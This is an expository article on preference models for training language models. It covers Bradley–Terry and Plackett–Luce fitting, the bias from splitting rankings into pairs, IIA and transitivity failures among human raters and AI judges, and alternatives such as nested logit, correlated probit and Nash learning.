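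The resulting error can be large. With the earlier weights of 5, 3 and 2, A comes first and C last in 30% of rankings, and the reverse happens in 7.5%. The best-and-worst pairs therefore favor A over C by four to one, when the true odds are 2.5 to one. The fitted gap is 1.39 instead of 0.92, and collecting more rankings does not shrink it. The gaps for the other two pairs are inflated too, but all three still fit a Bradley–Terry model exactly, so checking the fit on these pairs would not reveal the error. Keeping only neighbors in the ranking causes the opposite error. A and C are neighbors mostly when the race between them was close, so the odds fall to about two to one.

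Incomplete rankings need the same care when they are split into pairs. Suppose a rater marks the best and the worst of four answers and leaves the middle two unordered. This gives five pairs. The three that include the best answer are safe to use, but the two in which a middle answer beats the worst one bias the fit. Khetan and Oh's general method is to find each answer whose order relative to every other answer is known, and to pair it with every answer ranked below it. Developers may weight the resulting groups of pairs differently, and Khetan and Oh show that the weights affect the accuracy of the estimates.

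The alternative is to add up the probabilities of all the complete rankings that fit what the rater said. If the rater left two answers unordered, only two rankings fit. But if the rater said only which answer came tenth, the sum would include all 362,880 orders of the nine answers above it. Splitting was attractive because it avoids this kind of computation.

### What the pairs have in common

When a ranking is split into pairs, the noise on an answer affects every pair that contains it, but the Bradley–Terry likelihood treats the pairs as independent judgments. The six pairs among four answers can come out in 64 ways, and only 24 of those are rankings. The other 40 contain a cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. If the four answers are equally good, the Bradley–Terry likelihood gives 62.5% of the probability to these 40 outcomes, which no ranking can produce.

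The estimates still converge, but this makes them less precise than they could be. For equally good answers, the loss of precision can be calculated directly from the formulas. The table shows how much information each kind of feedback gives about the rewards. One unit is the information from one independent comparison between two answers drawn at random from the set.

| Answers shown | Pairs in the ranking | One pick | Ranking, full likelihood | Ranking, split into pairs |
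|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 1.33 | 2.33 | 2.25 |
| 4 | 6 | 1.50 | 3.83 | 3.60 |
| 9 | 36 | 1.78 | 12.3 | 10.8 |

A ranking of nine answers gives about as much information as 12 independent comparisons, and splitting it into pairs loses about an eighth of that. With four answers, the loss is only 6%. The larger danger is overconfidence, because a developer who treats the 36 pairs from nine answers as independent judgments will calculate standard errors about 45% too small.

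Zhu and colleagues prove the general result for rewards that are weighted sums of features. If raters follow the Plackett–Luce rule, fitting the full likelihood and splitting rankings into pairs both converge on the true reward weights in the directions the data cover. The error bound shrinks with the square root of the number of rankings, so four times as many rankings halve it. With enough data, the full likelihood is more precise. For finite samples, its bound is worse because it grows with the size of the displayed set, while the bound for split pairs does not. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to a loose proof. Han and Xu reach similar conclusions when each item has its own utility and the displayed sets vary in size, and they describe the choice of method as a trade-off between precision and computation.

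Even if the reward estimate converges, a language model trained on it may be poor. For any number of comparisons, Zhu and colleagues can construct a case with four possible answers in which a model that always gives the answer with the highest fitted reward loses at least 0.1 of true reward on average. Rewards for rarely compared answers are unreliable, so choosing the highest fitted reward tends to select an answer whose reward is overestimated. Zhu and colleagues therefore lower the estimated reward of answers that the data cover poorly. The loss then shrinks as comparisons accumulate, provided the data cover the best answers well enough. They argue that penalizing a model for moving away from the reference model, as Ouyang and colleagues did when training InstructGPT, has a similar effect.

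### Do larger sets really teach more?

In the table, a single ranking of nine answers can replace a dozen comparisons, but a rater has to read all nine to produce it. Zhu and colleagues cite research that recommends asking people to rank no more than seven options.

Under the Plackett–Luce rule, pairs from the same ranking are independent if they have no answer in common. A ranking of eight answers therefore contains four independent comparisons, such as A with B, C with D, E with F and G with H. In *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, Wang, Liu and Jin (2023) use this to prove that a learning algorithm needs fewer queries when each query covers more items, with a reduction roughly proportional to the number of items per query.

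Their proof relies on an odd procedure. To compare A with B four times, the algorithm puts four copies of each into one set and has the rater rank them all. The rule gives each copy its own draw of noise, so the ranking yields four independent judgments of A against B. A real rater would see four copies of the same two poems and judge them the same way each time. Wang and colleagues therefore warn that the benefit "might be an artifact of the PL model".

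The same doubt applies to ordinary sets of answers, not just to the artificial case of eight copies of two poems. The figure of 12.3 for nine answers assumes independent noise. If a rater is in the mood for rhyme, that mood affects the whole ranking of nine poems, so the ranking gives less information than the table suggests. Twelve comparisons by twelve different raters would average out such moods.

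Experiments have not settled whether the full likelihood or split pairs works better. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs, 2026) compared them on simulated robot arms, using an AI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, to rank three to five images by the robot's progress on its task. One reward model was fitted with the full likelihood and another with split pairs, using the same ranking format and number of queries. In two of the three tasks, one or the other gave the highest success rate among the preference-based methods. The paper reports that in every task the full likelihood matched or beat the other methods for at least one of the three set sizes, but this is a lenient test because it gives the full likelihood three chances per task. Katkuri and colleagues also cite Lee, Yi and Oh, who found that split pairs performed better in experiments and needed less computation, even though their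 theory favored longer rankings.

### Near-certain preferences

Fitted rewards also predict choices between pairs that no rater has compared, but a small change in one pair's probability can change these predictions a lot. Under Bradley–Terry, the odds of A beating C are the odds of A beating B times the odds of B beating C. Suppose A beats B with probability 0.99, which is odds of 99 to one, and B beats C with probability 0.02, which is odds of one to 49. The odds of A beating C are then 99/49, or about two to one, a probability of 0.67. If the first probability rises by 0.9 percentage points to 0.999, the odds of A beating C become 999/49, or about 20 to one, and the probability rises by 28 points to 0.95.

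Xu and Kankanhalli (2025) prove in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* that this effect occurs in any model where the probability of preferring one answer over another rises smoothly from zero to one with the difference in their scores. They also prove that the sensitivity has no upper limit as preferences approach certainty. Normally distributed noise weakens the effect but doesn't remove it. With such noise, the probability that A beats C in the same example rises from 0.61 to 0.85.

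It is hard to tell from raters' choices whether the true probability of preferring one response to another is 0.99 or 0.999. If it is 0.99, a hundred raters will all agree 37% of the time. A single careless click among a hundred labels can shift the estimate, which is one reason some developers use noise-corrected losses. Once the model predicts a choice with 99% confidence, each further choice that agrees contributes a gradient of only 0.01 to the reward gap, so the final gap may depend on when training stopped.

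Xu and Kankanhalli looked for the effect by using DPO to train a language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on artificial preferences among dogs, cats and birds. In one dataset, the preferred answer chose dogs over cats 99% of the time, and the share that chose cats over birds varied from 0 to 100% in steps of five percentage points. No example compared dogs with birds. The trained models' preference between dogs and birds swung from near zero to near one after comparatively small changes in the data, and the other orderings of the animals showed similar jumps. Some jumps came where the theory did not predict them, and Xu and Kankanhalli suggest that the model's existing biases and difficulties in optimization may be responsible.

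They also prove that the Plackett–Luce model for three or more options is less sensitive than Bradley–Terry, and suggest collecting longer rankings. The proof supports this advice less than it seems to, because it concerns the probability of a complete ranking. The probability that A beats C still depends on the rewards of A and C in the same way, and is just as sensitive as before. Longer rankings help because a rater who ranks A, B and C together compares A with C directly, so the developer doesn't have to infer that preference from comparisons with B.

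### Choosing which sets to show

Since labels cost money, developers want to show raters the most informative sets of answers. Zhu and colleagues suggest choosing pairs whose features differ in ways that earlier comparisons have covered poorly. For example, if raters have compared many short answers with long ones but few formal answers with casual ones, the next pair should differ in formality.

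*Comparing Few to Rank Many* (Thekumparampil, Hiranandani and colleagues, 2024) extends this idea to larger sets. It uses a D-optimal design, a standard tool for planning experiments, to choose the mix of sets that minimizes the volume of the region of plausible reward weights. A hundred answers contain about 17 trillion sets of ten, too many to check at every step, so the algorithm examines a random sample of sets each time and shifts the mix toward the most informative one it finds.

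In tests with simulated raters on three question-answering datasets, the algorithm recovered the order of the answers better than random selection did. It also did better on two of these datasets when the feedback came from their existing rankings. But the simulated raters followed the Plackett–Luce rule and the existing rankings had no noise, so the tests did not show whether real raters would judge the selected sets as reliably as random ones.

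The method measures how far the answers' features differ but not how predictable the outcome is. Under Bradley–Terry, the information in a pair is also proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability that A wins. A pair with even odds therefore gives about 25 times as much information as a pair with 99-to-1 odds and the same difference in features. A developer who follows this formula will show raters many pairs of nearly equal quality, and the model assumes that raters are no noisier on these pairs than on other pairs.

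## Consistency of choices across displayed sets

A developer who selects which answers to show raters assumes that the selection will not change what the fitted rewards mean. This holds under the Plackett–Luce rule, because each answer keeps the same weight whatever other answers are shown. Fixed weights lead to two predictions that data can contradict. The first, independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), is that adding an answer leaves the odds between the others unchanged. The second is that the answers fall into a single order, so majorities never prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

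### Dog, cat and feline

Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF and IIA*, give a small example in which the first prediction fails. Three messages, "dog", "cat" and "feline", are guesses at a person's favorite pet. Half of all people prefer dogs and half prefer cats. Shown only dog and cat, raters split evenly, so the two messages get equal weights. Raters have no reason to prefer either cat or feline to the other, so feline gets the same weight. The rule then predicts that each message will receive a third of the picks when all three are shown. But adding a synonym for cat doesn't change how many people prefer dogs, so dog keeps its 50%, cat and feline get 25% each, and the odds of dog against cat move from one to one to two to one.

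Economists usually tell this story about red and blue buses. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) credits that version to Gérard Debreu in 1960.

The odds in the example shift because the data pool two kinds of people, each of whom chooses consistently. They also shift when every rater follows the Plackett–Luce rule exactly. Suppose dog lovers give dog a weight of 9 and each of the other two messages a weight of 1, while cat lovers give dog a weight of 1 and each of the others a weight of 9. The pool still splits evenly between dog and cat. With all three on display, dog lovers pick dog 9/11 of the time and cat lovers 1/19 of the time, which averages 43.5% instead of the third that IIA implies. This pooled model is a mixed logit, and it violates IIA even though each rater satisfies it. A failure of IIA in pooled data therefore does not by itself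 show that any rater's judgment depends on the displayed set.

### One population, three sets of rewards

If raters follow the Plackett–Luce rule, picks, pairs and rankings all lead to the same weights. If they don't, the weights depend on the format. Xu and colleagues consider a population in which all raters like answers y1 and y2 equally, but 60% prefer both to y3 and 40% prefer y3. Suppose raters break ties at random. Since y1 and y2 are interchangeable, we can give each a weight of 1 and call y3's weight w. Most raters prefer both y1 and y2 to y3, so w should be below 1.

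If raters pick the best of the three, y1 and y2 each get 30% of the picks and y3 gets 40%. The rule reproduces these shares exactly with w = 0.4/0.3 = 4/3. The fitted reward model ranks y3 first only because the majority split its picks between two good answers.

If raters compare pairs, y3 wins 40% of the time against y1 and 40% against y2. The fitted weight of y3 relative to each is w = 0.4/0.6 = 2/3, which correctly ranks y3 below both.

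Xu and colleagues derive both of those results but do not work out the case of full rankings. The calculation is short. Raters in the 60% group put y3 last, so the rule gives each of their rankings the probability 1/(2 + w) × 1/(1 + w). Raters in the 40% group put y3 first, which gives w/(2 + w) × 1/2. Apart from a constant, the average log-likelihood is

0.4 log w − log(2 + w) − 0.6 log(1 + w).

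Its slope is zero when 0.4/w = 1/(2 + w) + 0.6/(1 + w), which simplifies to 1.2w² + w − 0.8 = 0. The positive solution is w = 1/2. Rankings also give the right order, but they exaggerate the gap.

| Source of the fit | Weight of y3 | Implied share for y3 against y1 | Implied share of picks for y3 from all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks | 4/3 | 57% | 40% |
| Pairs | 2/3 | 40% | 25% |
| Rankings | 1/2 | 33% | 20% |
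| What raters do | | 40% | 40% |

No value of w matches both columns of the last row. A value fitted to picks or to pairs reproduces the kind of choice it was fitted to but mispredicts the other, and a value fitted to rankings mispredicts both.

Training then magnifies the differences. With equal starting probabilities and β = 0.1, the ideal trained model raises each weight to the tenth power. For the same raters with the same tastes, it would write y3 about 90% of the time after training on picks, 0.9% after training on pairs and 0.05% after training on rankings.

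How developers split the data into pairs matters too. Splitting each ranking into all its pairs removes the exaggeration in this population and gives w = 2/3, because y3 ranks above y1 in 40% of the rankings. Pairing the winner of each pick with each loser doesn't remove the exaggeration in Xu and colleagues' triple. Raters pick y3 40% of the time and y1 30% of the time, so y3 beats y1 by four to three in the resulting pairs, and w is 4/3 again. The 30% who pick y2 also prefer y1 to y3, but their picks don't record that. Xu and colleagues suggest that converting a pick into several pairwise choices might be more robust, though they warn that it may have other flaws.

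### The Oppenheimer experiment

The triple contains two good answers and one less popular one by construction. Xu and colleagues prove that something similar happens when a language model generates the displayed sets, as it does in practice. They assume two kinds of answer and two kinds of rater, each of whom likes only one kind. If the model writes 80% of its answers in the majority's preferred style, and raters see four at a time, then that style fills about 66% of the places in sets that contain both styles. If 60% of raters like the majority's style, they pick it from these sets only 60% of the time. A reward model that gave every answer the same reward would predict 66%, so fitting it to these choices lowers the reward of the majority's style. This can't happen with pairs, because the majority's style fills only half the places in a pair that contains both styles, and raters still pick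 it 60% of the time.

In their simulations of this population, models trained with either standard reward modeling or DPO learned to write almost exclusively in the majority's style when the displayed sets were pairs, but almost exclusively in the minority's style when the sets were larger. The starting model helped cause this failure because it already tended to produce popular answers, which filled the sets and competed with each other for raters' choices.

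The researchers also ran an experiment with real text, using one prompt, "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?", and answers from two OpenAI models. GPT-3.5 tended to give a short correct answer, and GPT-4 tended to add information about Oppenheimer. The researchers sampled 100 answers from each model for training and validation and another 100 from each for testing. They also used GPT-4 to simulate the raters. For each choice, they told it either to look for a concise answer (with probability 0.3) or to imagine wanting to learn more (with probability 0.7). The simulated raters chose an answer from GPT-4 about 70% of the time, regardless of how many answers they saw.

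The researchers trained a reward model based on PaLM 2 XXS, a small Google language model, on 800 choices. The choices were either all from pairs, with one answer each from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, or all from sets of four, with one answer from GPT-3.5 and three from GPT-4. The researchers then tested the model on 1,000 new pairs and averaged the results over three runs. After training on pairs, the reward model agreed with the simulated rater about 70% of the time, close to the highest accuracy possible without access to the rater's instruction. After training on sets of four, its accuracy was below 50%, worse than guessing, and it tended to score GPT-3.5's answers higher.

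By the same arithmetic as in the triple, the lone GPT-3.5 answer gets 30% of the picks, and the three GPT-4 answers share 70%, or about 23% each. The rule therefore gives the GPT-3.5 answer 1.29 times the weight of each GPT-4 answer.

This shows that the failure can occur in a neural reward model trained on real text, but it is weak evidence about how often it does. The raters were simulated, with two sharply opposed instructions and little reason to distinguish between answers of the same style. The researchers report results for one prompt, though they write that others gave similar results. The reward model was small even for its time. The researchers also chose the one-to-three split, whereas a developer who samples four answers from one model will get a different mix each time.

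Xu and colleagues concede that the flaw "is not pronounced" in the most common method, which fits a reward model to pairs and then optimizes the language model against it. Lambert says almost everyone trains on pairs, so most current systems largely avoid the problem. It becomes a practical risk when a developer trains on choices from larger sets instead.

Pairs don't protect every training method, though. Inclusive learning, which aims to reproduce the range of preferences in a population, uses the log-probability of an answer as its reward. Suppose 60% of raters like one idea and 40% like another, and the language model can phrase the first idea in ten equally good ways. If the second idea also has ten phrasings, the fitted model expresses the first idea 60% of the time, as intended. If the second has 100 phrasings, the first idea's share falls to 13%, and with 1,000 it falls to 1.5%. The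 odds between a phrasing of the first idea and a phrasing of the second are still three to two, but the second idea's total probability is summed over far more phrasings. Long answers can be reworded in many more ways than short ones, so Xu and colleagues expect such methods to favor longer answers.

### What happens when people see a third option

*Deep Architectures for Learning Context-dependent Ranking Functions* (2018) distinguishes three effects from consumer research that a third option can have on a choice. In the similarity effect, similar options divide their supporters, as in the cat example. The compromise effect makes an option more attractive when a new, more extreme option turns it into the middle one. The attraction effect makes an option more attractive when a slightly worse version of it appears.

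Joel Huber and colleagues devised the standard test of the attraction effect in 1982, and *Instructed to Bias* (2023) adapts it for language models. In the control condition, people choose between two comparable brands, such as a cheaper one and a higher-quality one. The other condition adds a third brand that is worse than the second but not clearly worse than the first. Almost nobody should want this decoy, and under IIA it should not change the odds between the first two. The effect is present if people shift toward the second brand.

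If utilities do not depend on the displayed set, no random-utility model allows an added option to raise the probability of choosing an existing one. If B has the highest noisy utility among A, B and C, it also has a higher noisy utility than A. The probability of picking B from all three therefore cannot exceed the probability of picking it over A alone, whatever the distribution of the noise terms and however they are correlated. If adding C as a decoy raises B's share from 50% to 60%, no mixture of fixed tastes can explain the increase, so C must have changed how at least some people valued A and B.

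For raters, a decoy might be a second draft of poem B with a clumsy last line. Such sets probably arise by accident, because samples from one language model often resemble each other. It is much less clear whether raters respond to them as shoppers do. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues cite Austin Benson and colleagues (2016), who found that many datasets of choices violate IIA, but choosing products or routes is a different task from reading two explanations of photosynthesis. A rater with clear written instructions may be less influenced by a decoy, while a tired rater who has to read four long answers may be more influenced, since an obviously worse copy makes one comparison easy.

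AI judges also violate IIA. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) tested several language models on six conditions of rational choice, and IIA was the one they satisfied least well. Adding an option that was plainly worse than another routinely changed the odds between the original two. Yet when a language model has to state its choice in a single token, it selects that token by the Plackett–Luce rule. This is compatible with the violations because any nonzero probabilities for one displayed set fit the rule if each option's utility is the logarithm of its probability. The rule constrains the choices only when the same utilities must also fit a second set.

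A developer could test this directly with a small experiment that shows A and B to one random group of raters and A, B and C to another, then compares the ratio of picks for A to picks for B. Detecting a shift as large as the one in the cat example, from even odds to two to one, would take about 130 picks of A or B in each group. A dataset that uses only one set size and never repeats an answer in a different set can't provide this comparison.

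### Nested logit and correlated probit

Both of the classical remedies for near-duplicates keep the idea of noisy utility but let similar answers share some of their noise.

Nested logit, which Daniel McFadden introduced in 1978, sorts the options into groups called nests. *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (2025) lists it among the models that economists developed to allow richer patterns of substitution. Each nest has a parameter λ between 0 and 1, and its total weight is

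(sum of exp(u/λ) over the answers in the nest)^λ.

The probability of choosing each nest follows the Plackett–Luce rule with these total weights. Within the chosen nest, the probability of choosing each answer follows the same rule with utilities u/λ. If λ = 1, the model is the ordinary Plackett–Luce rule. As λ shrinks, the answers in a nest share more of their noise, and a duplicate adds less to the nest's total weight.

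In the pet example, suppose cat and feline are in one nest, dog is in another, and every utility is zero. The cat nest has a weight of 2^λ and dog has a weight of 1, so dog's share of the picks is 1/(1 + 2^λ). That is 33% at λ = 1, 41% at λ = 0.5 and close to 50% when λ is near zero. The same model can also account for the triple. With y1 and y2 in one nest, λ near zero and y3 at a weight of 2/3, it predicts that y3 gets 40% of the picks from the triple and wins 40% of its pairs.

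However, someone has to define the nests. A transport planner can put buses in one nest and trains in another, but answers to an open question have no obvious groups. Two poems may share a rhyme scheme, while one of them shares its joke with a third. Any set of separate nests will ignore some of these similarities. The ordinary rule also still applies inside each nest. Estimating λ can be difficult too. If y1 and y2 are equally good, the model predicts an even split between them and the same results against y3 for every value of λ, so pairwise comparisons cannot be used to estimate it.

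Correlated probit, which doesn't need nests, gives the answers normally distributed utilities, with a mean for each answer and a covariance for each pair. If cat, feline and dog have equal means and independent noise, dog gets 33% of the picks. Its share rises to 45% when the correlation between cat and feline is 0.9, and to 50% when it is one.

In this example, raters split evenly on every pair whatever the correlation, so pairwise choices can't show whether cat and feline are near-synonyms or unrelated. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove more generally that for any correlated probit model with at least three answers, infinitely many others predict exactly the same pair probabilities. Choices from sets of three are enough to identify the means and covariances, apart from the usual arbitrary zero point and scale and any noise that all the answers share.

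Their proof for three answers works in a plane, because only differences in utility matter and two numbers are enough to describe each draw. Three lines divide the plane into six slices, one for each ranking. The probabilities of the slices determine how far the bell-shaped distribution of draws is shifted and stretched. These probabilities can be calculated from raters' picks, because each ranking's probability is the difference between two observable choice probabilities. For example, the probability of the ranking A, B, C equals the probability that B beats C minus the probability that B beats both A and C. For more than three answers, the researchers combine overlapping triples, and the number of triples needed grows roughly with the square of the number of answers.

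This gives developers a reason to collect picks from three answers. Such picks were misleading in the triple because the standard model assumes IIA, but they are informative without that assumption. The drawback is that the developer has to estimate many more quantities. For a hundred answers, the standard model has 99 free rewards, and correlated probit adds nearly 5,000 covariances. Correlated probit also has no simple formula for the probability of a pick from a large set. The theory assumes repeated observations of the same answers, but in language-model training each item is an answer to a particular prompt, and raters may see it only once. A practical reward model would have to predict the covariances of new answers from their text.

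Cherapanamjeri and colleagues report improved personalization on several real datasets. If a user's tastes for two answers are correlated, a choice about one provides information about the other, which it would not if the noise were independent. But neither remedy can account for a decoy that raises the share of the answer it resembles, because both are random-utility models with fixed utilities.

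### Transitivity with noise

A single scale also restricts the pattern of results across pairs. A person's preferences are transitive if preferring A to B and B to C implies preferring A to C. Because choices vary, researchers state versions of this condition in terms of probabilities. Weak stochastic transitivity requires that if A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time, then A beats C at least half the time. Under the same conditions, strong stochastic transitivity requires A to beat C at least as often as A beats B and at least as often as B beats C.

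In the earlier example, A beats B 62.5% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time. The weak condition requires A to beat C at least 50% of the time, and the strong condition requires at least 62.5%. The Bradley–Terry prediction of 71.4% satisfies both. Toyoda (2026) points out in *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* that Bradley–Terry and Thurstone's model imply the weak condition because each gives every item a single score. If the noise is also independent and identically distributed, the strong condition follows too.

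The strong condition can fail without any rater error when two answers are nearly identical. Let B be poem A with a typo, and let C be a different poem of about the same quality. Say 95% of raters prefer A to B, because the typo is the only difference. The typo hardly matters in a comparison with C, so B might beat C 52% of the time and A might beat C 54% of the time. Strong transitivity requires A to beat C at least 95% of the time. Correlated probit can produce these numbers because A and B share almost all their noise. The model always satisfies the weak condition, since the answer with the higher mean wins more than half the time.

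Under Bradley–Terry, the odds in this example should multiply to about 20 to one for A against C, but the actual odds are closer to 1.2 to one. This product rule is the part of Luce's axiom that pairwise data can test. *Similar Models, Broken Odds: Where Luce's Axiom Fails in Chatbot Arena* (2026) tests it on votes from Arena's visitors.

Even weak transitivity can fail when every rater is perfectly consistent. Divide the raters into three equal groups with these rankings:

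- The first group prefers A to B and B to C.
- The second prefers B to C and C to A.
- The third prefers C to A and A to B.

Two thirds of raters can prefer A to B, two thirds B to C, and two thirds C to A. The Marquis de Condorcet described such majority cycles in the eighteenth century. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to equal numbers of all three comparisons gives the answers equal rewards, because each answer wins as often as it loses. The model therefore predicts an even split for each pair, despite the two-thirds majorities. A developer couldn't tell from the rewards alone whether the raters had these cyclic preferences or found the answers equally good.

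Disagreement between consistent raters can explain only some cycles. In *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*, Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025) give the condition for any mixture of transitive rankings over up to five options. The share for A over B plus the share for B over C, minus the share for A over C, can't exceed one. The cycle above reaches this limit exactly, since 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1. If each majority in a cycle were 70%, the total would be 1.1, and some choices would have to come from something other than a transitive ranking.

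### Cycles among people and among AI judges

The classic evidence of cycles in human choices is Amos Tversky's 1969 study of gambles. In one of his sets, the first gamble offers a 7/24 chance of $5.00, and each later gamble raises the chance by 1/24 and lowers the prize by 25 cents, up to an 11/24 chance of $4.00. Someone comparing neighboring gambles may ignore the tiny difference in chance and take the larger prize. Comparing the first gamble with the last, the same person may notice the difference in chance and take the safer one, which completes a cycle. Raters could do something similar if they choose between similarly accurate answers by tone, but choose by accuracy when the difference is too large to ignore. Psychologists have kept testing how common such cycles are, and some studies are designed to separate real intransitivity from changing preferences.

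*LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) contains 1.3 million human preferences between answers to questions that need a detailed explanation, but it reports cycle rates only for AI judges. Most of the human data couldn't have supplied a meaningful rate. They come from Reddit and Stack Exchange, and one comment counts as preferred to another if it was posted later and still has a higher score. Scores are numbers on one scale, so they can't record a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, whatever the voters think, and neither can rankings.

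Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, fitted mixtures of Bradley–Terry models to human choices from the Moral Machine, an experiment in which people decide whom a runaway car should hit. Fitting these choices took the equivalent of about 2.6 separate scales rather than a single order. This is evidence of differences within the pooled population, but it doesn't show how many cycles the choices contain.

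Among AI judges, Jahan and colleagues found cycles in 4.7% of the triples they tested for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4-Scout and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5-flash. A judge choosing at random would produce cycles in at least 25% of triples. They prompted each judge three times per pair and kept the majority answer, which should have removed much of the random variation. Presentation order may still cause some of the cycles, since swapping the two answers changed how well Llama-4 and Gemini-2.5 agreed with people. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so the rates are weak evidence about newer judges.

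Chawla and colleagues controlled for presentation order when they asked seven open-weight language models to compare every pair of 50 items in each of four tasks: jokes, Moral Machine dilemmas, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes. In nearly every case, violations of strong transitivity were larger than independent noise around a single scale could explain. Significant intransitivity remained when the prompt and presentation order were fixed. For example, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

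They propose that a language model contains several coherent perspectives, which they call a "parliament of thoughts", and that a mixture of orders therefore predicts its choices better. The mixture may predict better even if that interpretation is wrong. Half-lives have one correct order, but the fit for Qwen 2.5 14B on that task used the equivalent of 4.5 scales. The extra scales look more like systematic mistakes than competing values.

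Song and colleagues got a milder result when they had ten Llama 2 and Llama 3 models choose between gambles, including Tversky's. In 60,000 choices, they found only 11 instances of substantial evidence against transitivity, all in versions tuned for chat. They tested weak transitivity and the mixture condition, which allow many patterns that violate strong transitivity, so the two studies don't contradict each other.

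Failing to find a violation is also weak evidence for a scale. Toyoda's test takes as its null hypothesis that weak transitivity is false. If three answers have a consistent order and every pair splits 60 to 40, the test needs about 105 comparisons of each pair to reject that hypothesis at the 5% level. Because many pairs get only one label, developers usually assume transitivity without being able to check it.

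### Doing without a single scale

A general pairwise preference model does not make this assumption. It takes a prompt and two answers together and estimates the probability that a rater prefers the first. Its only built-in constraint is that the probabilities for A over B and B over A sum to one. It can represent both the majority cycle, with three probabilities of 2/3, and the poem with a typo.

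A fully general model has less structure than a reward model, so it has to learn more from the same labels. For a hundred answers, it has 4,950 pair probabilities to learn, while a reward model has only 99 free reward differences. A smaller model gives each answer two coordinates, (a₁, a₂) for A and (b₁, b₂) for B, and sets the probability of A over B to σ(a₁b₂ − a₂b₁). Three answers spaced evenly on a circle around the origin then form a cycle, with each beating the next more often than not. This model needs only twice as many numbers as a reward model, but it can represent fewer patterns than a fully general one.

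Without rewards, developers need another definition of the best language model. Nash learning defines it through a game in which two language models answer the same prompt, and each is scored by the probability that raters prefer its answer. In equilibrium, neither can raise its score by changing how often it writes each answer. For the majority cycle, the equilibrium is to write A, B and C a third of the time each. Any answer wins half its comparisons against this mix on average. A model that always wrote A would lose two thirds of its comparisons to one that always wrote C.

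*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that if Bradley–Terry is correct, fully optimized RLHF and Nash learning settle on the same answer, the one with the highest reward. They can differ when Bradley–Terry is wrong, even if majority preferences contain no cycle. Suppose 55% of raters rank the answers A, B, C and 45% rank them B, C, A. A beats each rival with 55% of the vote, so Nash learning produces a model that always answers A. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to equal numbers of all three pairs gives A, B and C weights of about 1, 1.70 and 0.37. B gets the largest weight because it beats C every time. RLHF therefore settles on B, and the reward model predicts that B beats A 63% of the time when the true figure is 45%.

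Pairwise comparisons prevented a reward-model error in Xu and colleagues' triple, but they don't here. If raters had compared only A with B, the reward model would have ranked A first. Comparisons with C, which everyone likes less than B, reversed the order. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) reports the same kind of reversal in simulated RLHF. It also reports that maximal lotteries, as voting theorists call the equilibrium in Nash learning, kept the majority's choice. Voting theorists call this stability IIA too, though their condition differs from Luce's.

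It is debatable whether A is the better answer. It wins every majority vote, but 45% of raters rank it last, while everyone ranks B first or second. Nash learning uses only which answer wins and its share of the votes, and in this example a 51% majority would have the same effect as a 55% majority. The 2025 analysis of both methods shows that Nash learning can also collapse to a single answer, so dropping the scale doesn't by itself preserve minority preferences.

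A general pairwise model is also less convenient to use than a reward model. A reward model can score 16 candidate answers with 16 calculations and return the best, while a pairwise model needs up to 120 comparisons, and there may be no candidate that beats all the others. A general pairwise model also does not predict which of four pictures a user will choose, because pair probabilities alone do not determine how people choose from larger sets.

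## Errors and inconsistency within a single rater

Every model described so far allows a rater to compare A with B twice and choose differently. Few preference datasets can be used to measure how often this happens, because the same rater almost never sees the same pair twice. Datasets usually report how often two different raters agree, but that figure mixes each rater's own inconsistency with differences in taste, so it doesn't measure either one separately.

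### Agreement with oneself and with others

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) asked people to compare two answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. A language model wrote both answers, one with access to the person's stored memories and one without. Participants rated one answer as much better or slightly better, or the two as about the same. Three days later, ten of them judged some of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. Of the 75 repeated comparisons in which they had first preferred one answer, they preferred the same answer again in 51 (68.0%). The rate was 73.9% (34 of 46) when they had first rated the answer much better and 58.6% (17 of 29) when slightly better.

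If a participant had the same chance of choosing their favorite on both days and in every pair, a repeat rate of 68% would mean they chose it 80% of the time, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. This calculation treats every changed answer as a reversal, but some participants probably switched to "about the same", a label that made up 18% of the study's main data.

This sample is too small to support firm conclusions. Sampling error alone gives the overall rate a 95% interval of roughly 57% to 78%, and the real uncertainty is larger because the 75 judgments came from only ten people. The gap between "much" and "slightly" could be anywhere from 37 percentage points in the expected direction to 7 points in the opposite direction. The researchers had also selected pairs whose answers differed substantially, which probably made the choices easier than usual. They still relied on the difference, keeping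 only the 291 pairs judged "much better" for their reward model.

Researchers have measured agreement between raters for longer. OpenAI's raters for InstructGPT agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, according to Ouyang and colleagues, and a separate group that supplied no training data agreed 77.3% of the time. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) reports 72% agreement on comparisons of summaries. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), the researchers themselves picked the same answer out of four about 60% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance.

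On the same pairs, people should agree with themselves at least as often as with strangers, because differences in taste add to the disagreement between two people but not to one person's inconsistency. The studies don't show otherwise, because they used different tasks. OpenAI gave its raters detailed instructions and answered their questions in a shared chat room, while the participants in the memory study judged answers meant for themselves and could declare a tie.

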